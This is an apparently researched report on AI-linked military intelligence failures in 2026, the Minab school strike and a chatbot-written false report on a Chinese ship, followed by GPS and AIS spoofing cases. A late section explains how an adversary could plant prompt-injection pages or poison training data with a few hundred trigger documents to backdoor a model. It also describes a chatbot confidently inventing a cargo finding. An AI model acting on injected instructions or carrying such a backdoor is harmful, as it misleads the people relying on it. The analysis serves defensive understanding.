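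MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in corrections. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two of the systems analysts use to record what they see in images have never been linked to the official database. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand.

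It isn't clear who was responsible for correcting the Minab entry. A person familiar with the process told the Post that it was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA, and that the volume of data could have overwhelmed them.

According to the New York Times, targeting officials used images that nobody had updated for seven years. If that is right, somebody could have recognised the school in them, because images from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the separate entrances and very likely the soccer pitch. The analyst in 2019 noticed the school without newer images. Reports on the strike often blame the old images, and newer ones would have given reviewers another chance to notice.

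### The reviews before the attack

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said this shortened the time for finalising targets. CENTCOM gave high priority to the IRGC's navy, and staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification. Maven then listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

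Under American doctrine, a commander with a target list may order "target vetting" to catch such errors. Officials review the intelligence behind each target, look at new images and consider any disagreement about what the place is. The analyst's remark could have come up at this stage. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it before the opening day of a war. CENTCOM reviewed targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether it ordered vetting. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have gone through an updated check.

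Another check, which had become routine but was never mandatory, came from teams that map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Biden administration built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, cutting about 90% of staff across a number of teams and leaving fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one.

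If checking each site took four hours, one person could check two a day and would need 500 working days for a list of 1,000. Ten people would need 50 working days. They could not have finished in the last days of February, but they could have started with the oldest entries or the sites nearest to homes and schools.

No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the shortage of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning. They didn't know whether a review would have raised doubts. Someone whose whole job was to look for civilians would probably have noticed a playground, though earlier reviewers had missed it or failed to act on it.

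### 28 February 2026

The governor of the province said the attack took place at about 10.45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A father who lost two sons told the Post that he reached the school at about 11.20, after a call asking parents to collect their children. He said the attack began while he was waiting outside. Whichever time is correct, the children were still in the building because the war had begun on a school morning. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

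Early accounts differed on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the United States had listed the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot nearby. Later reports on the inquiry said the building was listed as a naval or IRGC facility. The sources may have been describing the same faulty entry from memory, or different entries for a crowded site.

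The death tolls also differ. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and reconstruct family trees. In October it counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, including casualties at an adjacent pharmacy. Newsweek gave 156 dead, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times gave nearly 200 dead in June and more than 150, at least 123 of them children, in September. Iranian state media reported at least 175 in the first days, and Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. Airwars offers the best-documented minimum, but its method could miss victims whose names never became public.

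The strike left good physical evidence, unlike many incidents that are difficult to attribute. Eight munitions experts who watched a video of the attack for the Post identified a Tomahawk, a missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran might have done it, and in July he told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Cooper acknowledged to Congress only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

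Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians. The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that its failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

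### Where the accounts come from

Less is publicly known about the Minab school strike than it seems. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post independently reported that a preliminary inquiry pointed to an American strike and probably to bad intelligence. Their sources could not yet explain why outdated information was used or who had failed to verify it.

Most of the detail came later, from Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's June article about the analyst's remark and its September article about Maven, and The Decoder, Hindustan Times, Zee News and many others summarised them. The claim of over-reliance on AI therefore appears in many places but comes from one investigation, although a substantial one. For the September article, Bloomberg spoke to officials directly involved in the inquiry and to more than two dozen other people. All of them asked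 not to be named.

On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry. Cooper chose an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it, and the general submitted a report in April. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the main inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

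### Over-reliance on AI, or ordinary human error

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

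Both statements can be true, because Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while its users believed it was also performing a check that nobody had built. In UNIDIR's terms, this would be an error of omission. CENTCOM's staff had only the absence of a warning, which is harder to question than the explicit advice people could accept or reject in the automation bias experiments described earlier.

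It's less clear who should have corrected the misunderstanding. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often form their own ideas of what the tools do, whatever the contract specifies. Palantir had former senior officers working inside CENTCOM's headquarters to keep the software running. They might have noticed what the staff believed, though no report establishes that they did.

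In March, former military officials quoted by Semafor instead blamed the people who collect intelligence and study satellite pictures to prepare target lists, according to in.gr's Greek summary of the report, *Ο ανθρώπινος παράγοντας και όχι η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ευθύνεται για την επίθεση* (2026). They argued that AI tools mainly help to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a "deliberate target", a fixed place that planners had chosen in advance. A former senior defence official similarly told the Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a list.

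This argument is persuasive about how the school got onto the list. Analysts classified the site long before Maven became central to American operations, and people failed to correct the error. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in pictures hardly matters, because nobody needed software to find the building.

The former officials explain less well why the school was still on the list on 28 February. According to Bloomberg, Maven ingested the wrong classification and helped turn it into a recommendation for the first day. If staff had spent hours on the list rather than minutes, one of them might have asked about the site. But people had looked at the same building several times without hurrying and left the entry unchanged. The IRGC's navy was also such a high priority that the site might well have appeared on a much shorter list drawn up by hand. It's therefore doubtful that removing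 Maven alone would have saved the school.

Maven's larger effect may have been on the number of targets. The expected number of wrong strikes is roughly:

N × e × (1 − c)

The number of wrong strikes depends on the number of targets, the share of entries that are wrong, and the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch. Suppose 1% of entries are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those. A campaign of 1,000 targets then produces one wrong strike, and a campaign of 13,000 produces 13. If hurried reviewers catch only half of the wrong entries, the larger campaign produces 65. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Software that speeds up list-making can cause more harm even if the share of wrong entries stays the same, because it adds targets and leaves reviewers less time to check each one.

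Larry Lewis, who used to advise the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, made a similar argument to Newsweek. In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions often caused such harm, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make this kind of error faster. He thought it mattered more whether anyone checks the result afterwards than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that AI tools lack features to protect civilians because armed forces seldom ask for them.

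Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worried more about the people who approve targets. He told O'Connor that they have so little time to review each file that mistakes are inevitable. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The Minab strike partly supports these warnings. The target needed human approval, but that gave no protection against an error in the file. However, the error was made long before the rush, and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the entry.

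Feldstein also doubted the value of the speed, and thought American leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, but the war was still going on in late November. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that a fast first blow reduced Iran's ability to hit back. That may justify a rapid opening, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked fixed sites in the years before the war.

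### More AI as the remedy

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM also uses more public information and refreshes planned targets more thoroughly before authorising a strike. In June the Pentagon introduced a project that uses AI agents for similar work. A person familiar with Palantir's changes said they had already caught some anomalies.

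A program that compared every target entry with Google Maps and Iranian business directories could plausibly have flagged the school. It could also have checked thousands of entries in the time an analyst needs for a handful, so this is one of the better uses of AI in targeting. The former officials who spoke to Semafor would probably approve, since they thought AI was unlikely to have made the mistake at Minab. In the formula above, such a program would raise c without lowering N.

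Maven still can't correct the official database, so a person has to act on every warning, and at Minab several people had a chance to correct the entry and didn't. Staff may also trust the new check too much. Some apparently relied on Maven to warn them before it could, and they now have a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike. The check could miss a school that opened recently and has no website.

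*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven when it began in 2017, told reporters that targeting had become a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs even then. New software doesn't replace those people, because someone still has to decide whether a flagged building is a school.

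### Which step failed at Minab

The interpreting step failed first, because the database still labeled a school as a military site. Reviewers and commanders then approved the target without correcting the label, so the deciding step failed too.

A proper check would have taken perhaps a few hours, and a web search might have been enough. The time available was nearly seven years counting from the analyst's remark in 2019, or probably days counting from Maven's recommendation. Nobody has published how long any reviewer spent on the site.

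The analyst caught the error, but the warning didn't reach anyone who could remove the target. Neither Maven nor a later reviewer stopped the strike.

There is strong evidence that outdated intelligence led to the strike, and fairly good evidence that Maven processed and recommended the target. The claim that over-reliance on AI contributed is credible but comes from anonymous officials through one news organisation, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault. No public evidence indicates that an AI system itself mistook the school for a military building.

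## The false AI-written intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026

People had written the false label at Minab years earlier. In the same war, an analyst using a chatbot produced a new false finding, and American forces began to act on it.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report circulating in the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation.

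### What CNN's sources say

The analyst began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined open sources with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

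Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* and UDN's *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截 知情人士：差點開戰* relay CNN's account, in which some claims have more sources than others. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two, and one other person, said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

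All of these people were anonymous, and no official statement supports their account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. CENTCOM did not immediately answer a request either, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Nobody has published the report, the chatbot's answer or the ship's name, and CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

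CNN also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon has its own platform, GenAI.mil, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that nobody has shown it was used. Most accounts describe a chatbot that drew on secret government information, which would suggest a system on a classified network. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* instead reports that the analyst entered the secret material into the chatbot. If so, it could have been any chatbot, though typing secrets into a public one would have been a serious security breach.

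China's only official response on record is from a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, whom Huxiu's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) quotes as being unaware of the situation. The commentary also links the episode to the channel for AI incidents that China and the US agreed on that month, although neither government has made the connection. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, that the two countries need ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises.

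A separate incident in April may have made the false report of a Chinese ship with a suspicious cargo easier to believe. American forces seized a container ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and the former US ambassador Nikki Haley said that it had been travelling from China to Iran with chemicals for missiles. China replied that the ship was foreign-flagged and objected to any "malicious association", as CGTN's *China opposes malicious association after US seizes ship in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports.

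### How a chatbot reaches a confident wrong answer

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on its training and the text it is given. It can produce a fluent sentence about a ship's cargo even when the text doesn't contain enough information to identify the cargo. Engineers call such a sentence a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in the sources.

Suppose a manifest lists "vacuum pumps, industrial, 40 units". Factories use them to package food and make electronics, and enrichment plants use them to make nuclear fuel. If an analyst in wartime asks whether the shipment could have a military use, the wording of the question already favours the answer "yes".

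The chatbot then searches for related documents. Many of the documents that mention both vacuum pumps and Iran will be about nuclear smuggling, because people rarely write reports about harmless pumps. An intercepted message mentions a buyer whose name resembles a sanctioned company's. The model may treat the two as the same company, which would make the documents seem to support each other. A cautious answer would be that the pumps have many uses and the buyer is unidentified. But the model is also likely to continue the text with the more interesting claim that "these items are consistent with a uranium enrichment programme".

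Training can make the problem worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that common tests reward guessing, because most don't deduct points for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

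Nobody outside the government can tell whether anything like this happened with the Chinese ship. The chatbot may have invented a fact, or it may have drawn a poor inference from an ambiguous manifest, as a hurried human might also have done.

### How the caveats disappear

Even a chatbot's cautious answer may not stay cautious for long. In the invented example, the wording could change like this:

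| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Manifest | "Vacuum pumps, industrial, 40 units" |
| Chatbot's answer | "Consistent with equipment used in uranium enrichment" |
| Drafted report | "The ship is transporting nuclear weapons components" |
| Briefing to the boarding team | "Nuclear cargo" |

The report can become false without anyone in this chain lying. "Consistent with" means only that the evidence doesn't rule something out, but a model told to write a clear, short report may well drop the phrase as padding, and a human editor might do the same. By the last stage, the reader has no way to learn about the pumps from the report.

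The second use of AI may therefore have done as much harm as the first. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes the result as the kind of document that military officials trust. They trust it because the format used to show that a trained person had done the work, but software can now produce the same format without that work.

News coverage dropped caveats in much the same way, probably without using AI. CNN reported "components", but the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to nuclear arms. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described an "automated military surveillance platform" instead of the analyst and the chatbot. CNN did not specify where the ship was going, but Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) says it was taking the components to Iran. Huxiu's commentary adds that a senior analyst stopped the operation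 at the last moment, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage. Either detail may be true, but neither appears in the fuller accounts of CNN's reporting.

### One source that looks like several

Those articles all relied on CNN's report, but a reader who saw them all might think a dozen news organisations had confirmed the story. Intelligence services call it circular reporting when several reports repeat one source and readers mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

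The difference can be calculated:

odds after the reports = odds before × Lⁿ

L is how many times more likely a source is to make the claim if the claim is true than if it is false, and n is the number of independent sources. Suppose L is 10 and, before any report arrives, there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, or odds of 1 to 99.

| Independent sources | Chance that the claim is true |
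|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

If three reports copy the first source, n is still 1 and the chance is still 9%, so a commander who counts reports instead of sources will be ten times too confident.

False intelligence reports were a problem long before chatbots. In the best-known case, an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, made up a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005 found that American military intelligence had issued almost 100 reports from him in less than two years.

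Chatbots make circular reporting easier. Once an analyst files a report, it joins the government's holdings. A second analyst who asks another chatbot about the same ship may get an answer based on that report, reworded and with no visible link to it. Two answers from the same model aren't independent confirmation either, because they share the same training. There is no evidence that either happened here. But the chatbot had merged a manifest, open sources and intercepts, so a reader could easily have believed that each of the three separately indicated a nuclear cargo, when the only indication may have been the inference connecting them.

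### What the analytic standards require

American intelligence agencies have had written rules against these errors for years. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from their assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%.

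To meet this standard, a report on the imaginary pumps would have to state that the manifest lists equipment with many civilian uses, that the link to a sanctioned company is based on a similar name, and that this link came from a chatbot. It would also have to give a probability, presumably a low one, and few commanders would send aircraft on the basis of such a report.

The directive applies to finished analysis, and nobody has established whether the ship report counted as that or as a raw report, which passes on information for others to assess. If it was raw, it should not have contained a chatbot's conclusion.

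The rules also depend on the analyst knowing where a judgement came from. A chatbot can make this hard to tell, because a sentence copied from an intercept looks the same as one the model made up. Analysts need a way to trace each claim to a document. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Different departments use different tools under different rules. TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the ship report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence.

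U.S. intelligence agencies had already seen the danger. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that they thought the technology should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". By 2026 the pressure was to adopt it. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that three million civilian and military personnel be given AI tools "at all classification levels", in a memo quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Some older intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. Several sources thought that younger analysts in particular trusted the tools too readily.

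One source said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The scale of use makes this easy to believe. According to TechRadar, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. If only one answer in 10,000 contained a serious invention, ten million prompts would produce 1,000 of them. (The error rate is an assumption, and most of the prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence.)

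### Would it have happened without AI?

Global Times reports that many Chinese internet users thought the US military was blaming AI for its own poor analysis. They pointed to the weapons that were never found in Iraq and to the Sudanese medicine factory that the United States bombed in 1998 on faulty intelligence.

An even closer precedent dates from 1993, when American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals.

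Analysts can make this mistake without a chatbot, but one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The *Yinhe* intelligence went through an agency and weeks of diplomacy before anyone opened a container. In 2026, as far as CNN's account shows, one analyst and a chatbot were enough to get aircraft into the air.

### How an opponent could cause the same error on purpose

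In the ship case, CNN's sources describe an ordinary chatbot error that an analyst passed on, and nobody has reported any deception. But somebody who wanted American forces to board a Chinese ship could try to cause the same error deliberately in two main ways.

An opponent could plant text where a chatbot will find it when it searches for an answer. A false article linking a shipping company to a weapons programme might be enough to mislead it if little else has been written about the company. The planted page could also contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user, a technique known as prompt injection. An opponent could also poison the training data, so that the model learns the falsehood or a hidden behaviour before anyone uses it. Planted pages are easier to remove than poisoned training data, because an investigator can see which pages the chatbot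 retrieved but has no similar record for the training data.

Until recently, many researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would be impractical for a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to see whether the models would learn to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount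 of clean text, training 72 models in total.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about one part in 29,000 of the smallest model's training text and about one part in 620,000 of the largest model's. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. An armed force might well fine-tune a model on its own data.

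The study is a good reason not to assume that a large training set protects a model. It is much weaker evidence about planting false intelligence. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice, whereas a false belief about a ship would have to outweigh any true text in the training data. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at that size. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

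### The Pravda network

The evidence from real propaganda is harder to interpret. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, so some researchers suspect the articles are meant for chatbots.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33% of 450 answers. A 2024 audit, collected by the AI Incident Database, found that chatbots repeated Russian stories from fake local news sites at a similar rate.

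Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much less. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references came mostly in answers to narrow questions that better sources had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and they saw little sign of successful manipulation.

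The choice of questions explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about stories it knew the network had spread, and two of every three prompts in its standard method either assume the story is true or ask for help spreading it. This makes 33% a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. Neither study shows that the articles affected what the models learned in training, because a chatbot that searches the web could have found the articles when asked.

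The explanation based on gaps fits other evidence. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about claims just before it published its articles on those claims, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

This is less reassuring for an intelligence analyst than it sounds, because a question about one ship's cargo during a war is very narrow and there will be no fact-check to find. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims from an earlier war between Israel and Iran, in June 2025, and 94 of 330 answers contained false information. The chatbots most often repeated the claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran.

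### How the error was caught

The interpreting step failed when the chatbot misidentified the cargo and the analyst accepted its answer. The decisions to plan the interception and launch aircraft then relied on the false report. Officials stopped only the decision to board.

A proper check might have taken a few hours. Someone would have had to read the original manifest, ask Special Operations Command Pacific about it, and look for the intercept behind each claim. The time available is unknown because nobody has published the ship's position or the hour of the planned boarding. But a cargo ship travelling at 14 knots needs about 36 hours to reach a port 500 nautical miles away, so there was probably far more time than the minute the Patriot crews had.

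Human reviewers caught the error when aircraft were already flying, apparently without help from software. It isn't clear why they looked again. The review process worked, though very late, if that check was routine, but if somebody simply became suspicious, the next false report may get through.

The evidence that AI caused the error is direct but limited. If CNN's account is right, the chatbot's mistake started the whole operation, which makes AI's role clearer than at Minab. But the account comes from anonymous sources through a single news organisation, and no document or official has confirmed it.

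## False satellite-navigation signals against drones and ships

The false report of 2026 concerned a ship's cargo, but an opponent with a radio transmitter can also falsify a ship's or drone's position. Most ships and many drones find their way with a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or the European Galileo.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time the signal left. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so the signal takes roughly 0.07 seconds to arrive.

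The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong. Light covers about 30 m in 100 nanoseconds, so a clock error of a thousandth of a second would put every distance out by 300 km. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates:

measured distance = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation, so four satellites are enough to solve for the four unknowns.

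Because b is the same in every equation, an attacker gains little by delaying all the signals equally. The receiver would treat the delay as clock error and still show the right position. To shift the position, the attacker must mistime the signals by different amounts. For example, a receiver will place itself 30 m too far north if the signal from a satellite low in the northern sky arrives 100 nanoseconds early and the signal from one low in the southern sky arrives 100 nanoseconds late. The distances still agree with one another, so the receiver cannot detect the error by comparing them.

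Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate because they are unencrypted, their format is public, and most of their content is predictable. Military GPS signals are encrypted, so an outsider can't predict them.

Jamming is cruder than spoofing. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter on the same frequency can drown them in noise. The receiver loses its position and usually raises an alarm. A good spoofer first matches the real signals and slightly overpowers them, then gradually shifts the calculated position, so the receiver never loses its fix.

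### The drone at White Sands

On 19 June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin tested false satellite-navigation signals on a small helicopter drone in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as about five feet long and of a type that police forces use. It hovered 60 feet above the sand while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

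The drone took its height from an altimeter, not from GPS, but its software still used GPS for vertical speed. The false signals made the software compute that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards to compensate. A safety pilot stood ready to take over.

The team controlled the drone only briefly. Crashing a drone this way is fairly easy, but steering it precisely is hard, because the attacker must know its true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react. According to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012), the equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attack was harder than that price makes it sound. Shepard and colleagues thought that perhaps 100 or more university researchers worldwide could build such a device from scratch, each with a year of dedicated work.

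### The yacht off Italy

A year later the team ran a test on a 65-metre yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*. UT Austin says the yacht was about 30 miles off the Italian coast when two students on the upper deck pointed a briefcase-sized device at its GPS antennas.

The students made the yacht appear to drift sideways, as if an ocean current were pushing it. The captain steered the other way to correct the drift, and the chart showed the yacht back on course while it was actually moving away from it. The false drift began at 0.5 metres a second. The team raised it to 2 metres a second once the yacht was 200 metres off course, and stopped when it was 700 metres off.

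Accounts differ on what the crew noticed. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that the changes of course were too subtle to detect, even though the captain and crew knew about the test. iTnews' *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing* quotes Humphreys: "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it." People on board could also see a curve in the wake, while the chart showed a straight line. Both accounts may be right about different stages of the test, neither of which set off an alarm. At 15 knots, a sideways drift of 0.5 metres a second changes the heading by less than 4 degrees, and a drift of 2 metres a second changes it by about 15 degrees.

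Afterwards Bhatti and Humphreys fed the recorded data into a program that compares GPS with dead reckoning, an estimate of position from the ship's compass and speed. It checked every 250 seconds. The program missed the slow drift completely. In four of five runs it caught the fast drift before the yacht was 700 metres off course. (The yacht's speed sensor was broken, so they had to assume a constant speed.)

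They also calculated how well such a check could work in general. If a crew will tolerate one false alarm a month and the ship is in danger once it is 3 km off course, the best version of the program would still miss the worst kind of attack about two times in three. If the ship has 7 km to spare, it would almost always catch the attack in time. So the check works best in open water, where a wrong position does the least harm.

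### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170, an American stealth drone on a CIA mission. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's radio link, which made it fly home on autopilot using GPS. He said Iran then supplied false coordinates, and the drone landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials said at the time that they saw no sign of hostile action and that the operators had lost control of the drone after a malfunction.

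Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. But they mention a theory that Iran could have jammed the military signal and then spoofed civilian GPS, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS when it lost the military signal. Nobody outside the American government knows whether the drone had such a fallback.

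The drone had only minor damage, probably from a rough landing. That fits Iran's account but doesn't prove that anyone guided the drone down. Iran had an obvious reason to exaggerate its skill, and the United States had as much reason to hide a weakness. The Texas tests showed that spoofing a civilian drone was possible, which is weak evidence that a military drone could be spoofed.

### Warships that never left port

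Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. Websites such as MarineTraffic collect and publish these broadcasts. A ship's reported position can be false because its GPS receiver accepted a counterfeit signal, or because someone fabricated the broadcast without going near the ship.

On 18 and 19 June 2021, MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* sailing to Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. The tracks came within two nautical miles of the base, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. A live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, roughly 300 km away, according to Bateman's *HMS Defender* (Euronews, 2021).

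Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at Global Fishing Watch, which monitors shipping, had already been studying similar tracks. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* explains how he and his colleagues exposed them. In February 2021, tracks showed nine Swedish naval vessels out on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The analysts found a pattern in the technical details of the messages reporting these positions and searched a worldwide database for it. The same pattern appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 warships, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

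The analysts then compared the tracks with satellite images taken at the same moment. They had images of the right place for 15 ships from seven countries, and every one showed empty sea where AIS showed a ship. One false track showed the aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* sailing off Ireland with five other large warships. When the same 15 ships sent normal messages, the analysts could find them in the images.

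The analysts couldn't find out who had made the false tracks. Stations on land had received the false positions, but satellites had not. One position near Kiel, Germany, came from a receiver more than 300 miles away in Gdynia, Poland, although such receivers normally reach about 60 miles. This suggests somebody generated the tracks on a computer and fed them into the network that collects AIS data. Enthusiasts who ran simulated sailing races had already put imaginary yachts on public tracking sites in much the same way. But the false positions came through several stations, so the analysts couldn't trace them to one contributor.

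The choice of ships is weak evidence of Russian involvement. Eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies appeared to enter Russian or Russian-claimed waters, which could have supported a story about Western aggression. However, two Russian warships also appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. The editor of a repost of the US Naval Institute's *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* (2021) assumed in a note that Russia was responsible. Anders Puck Nielsen of the Royal Danish Defence College told Bateman that an "unknown actor" had probably meant the track as a warning to the crews of the two NATO ships. Humphreys, quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, thought a fake signal for HMS *Defender* would be easy to make, so there are many possible culprits.

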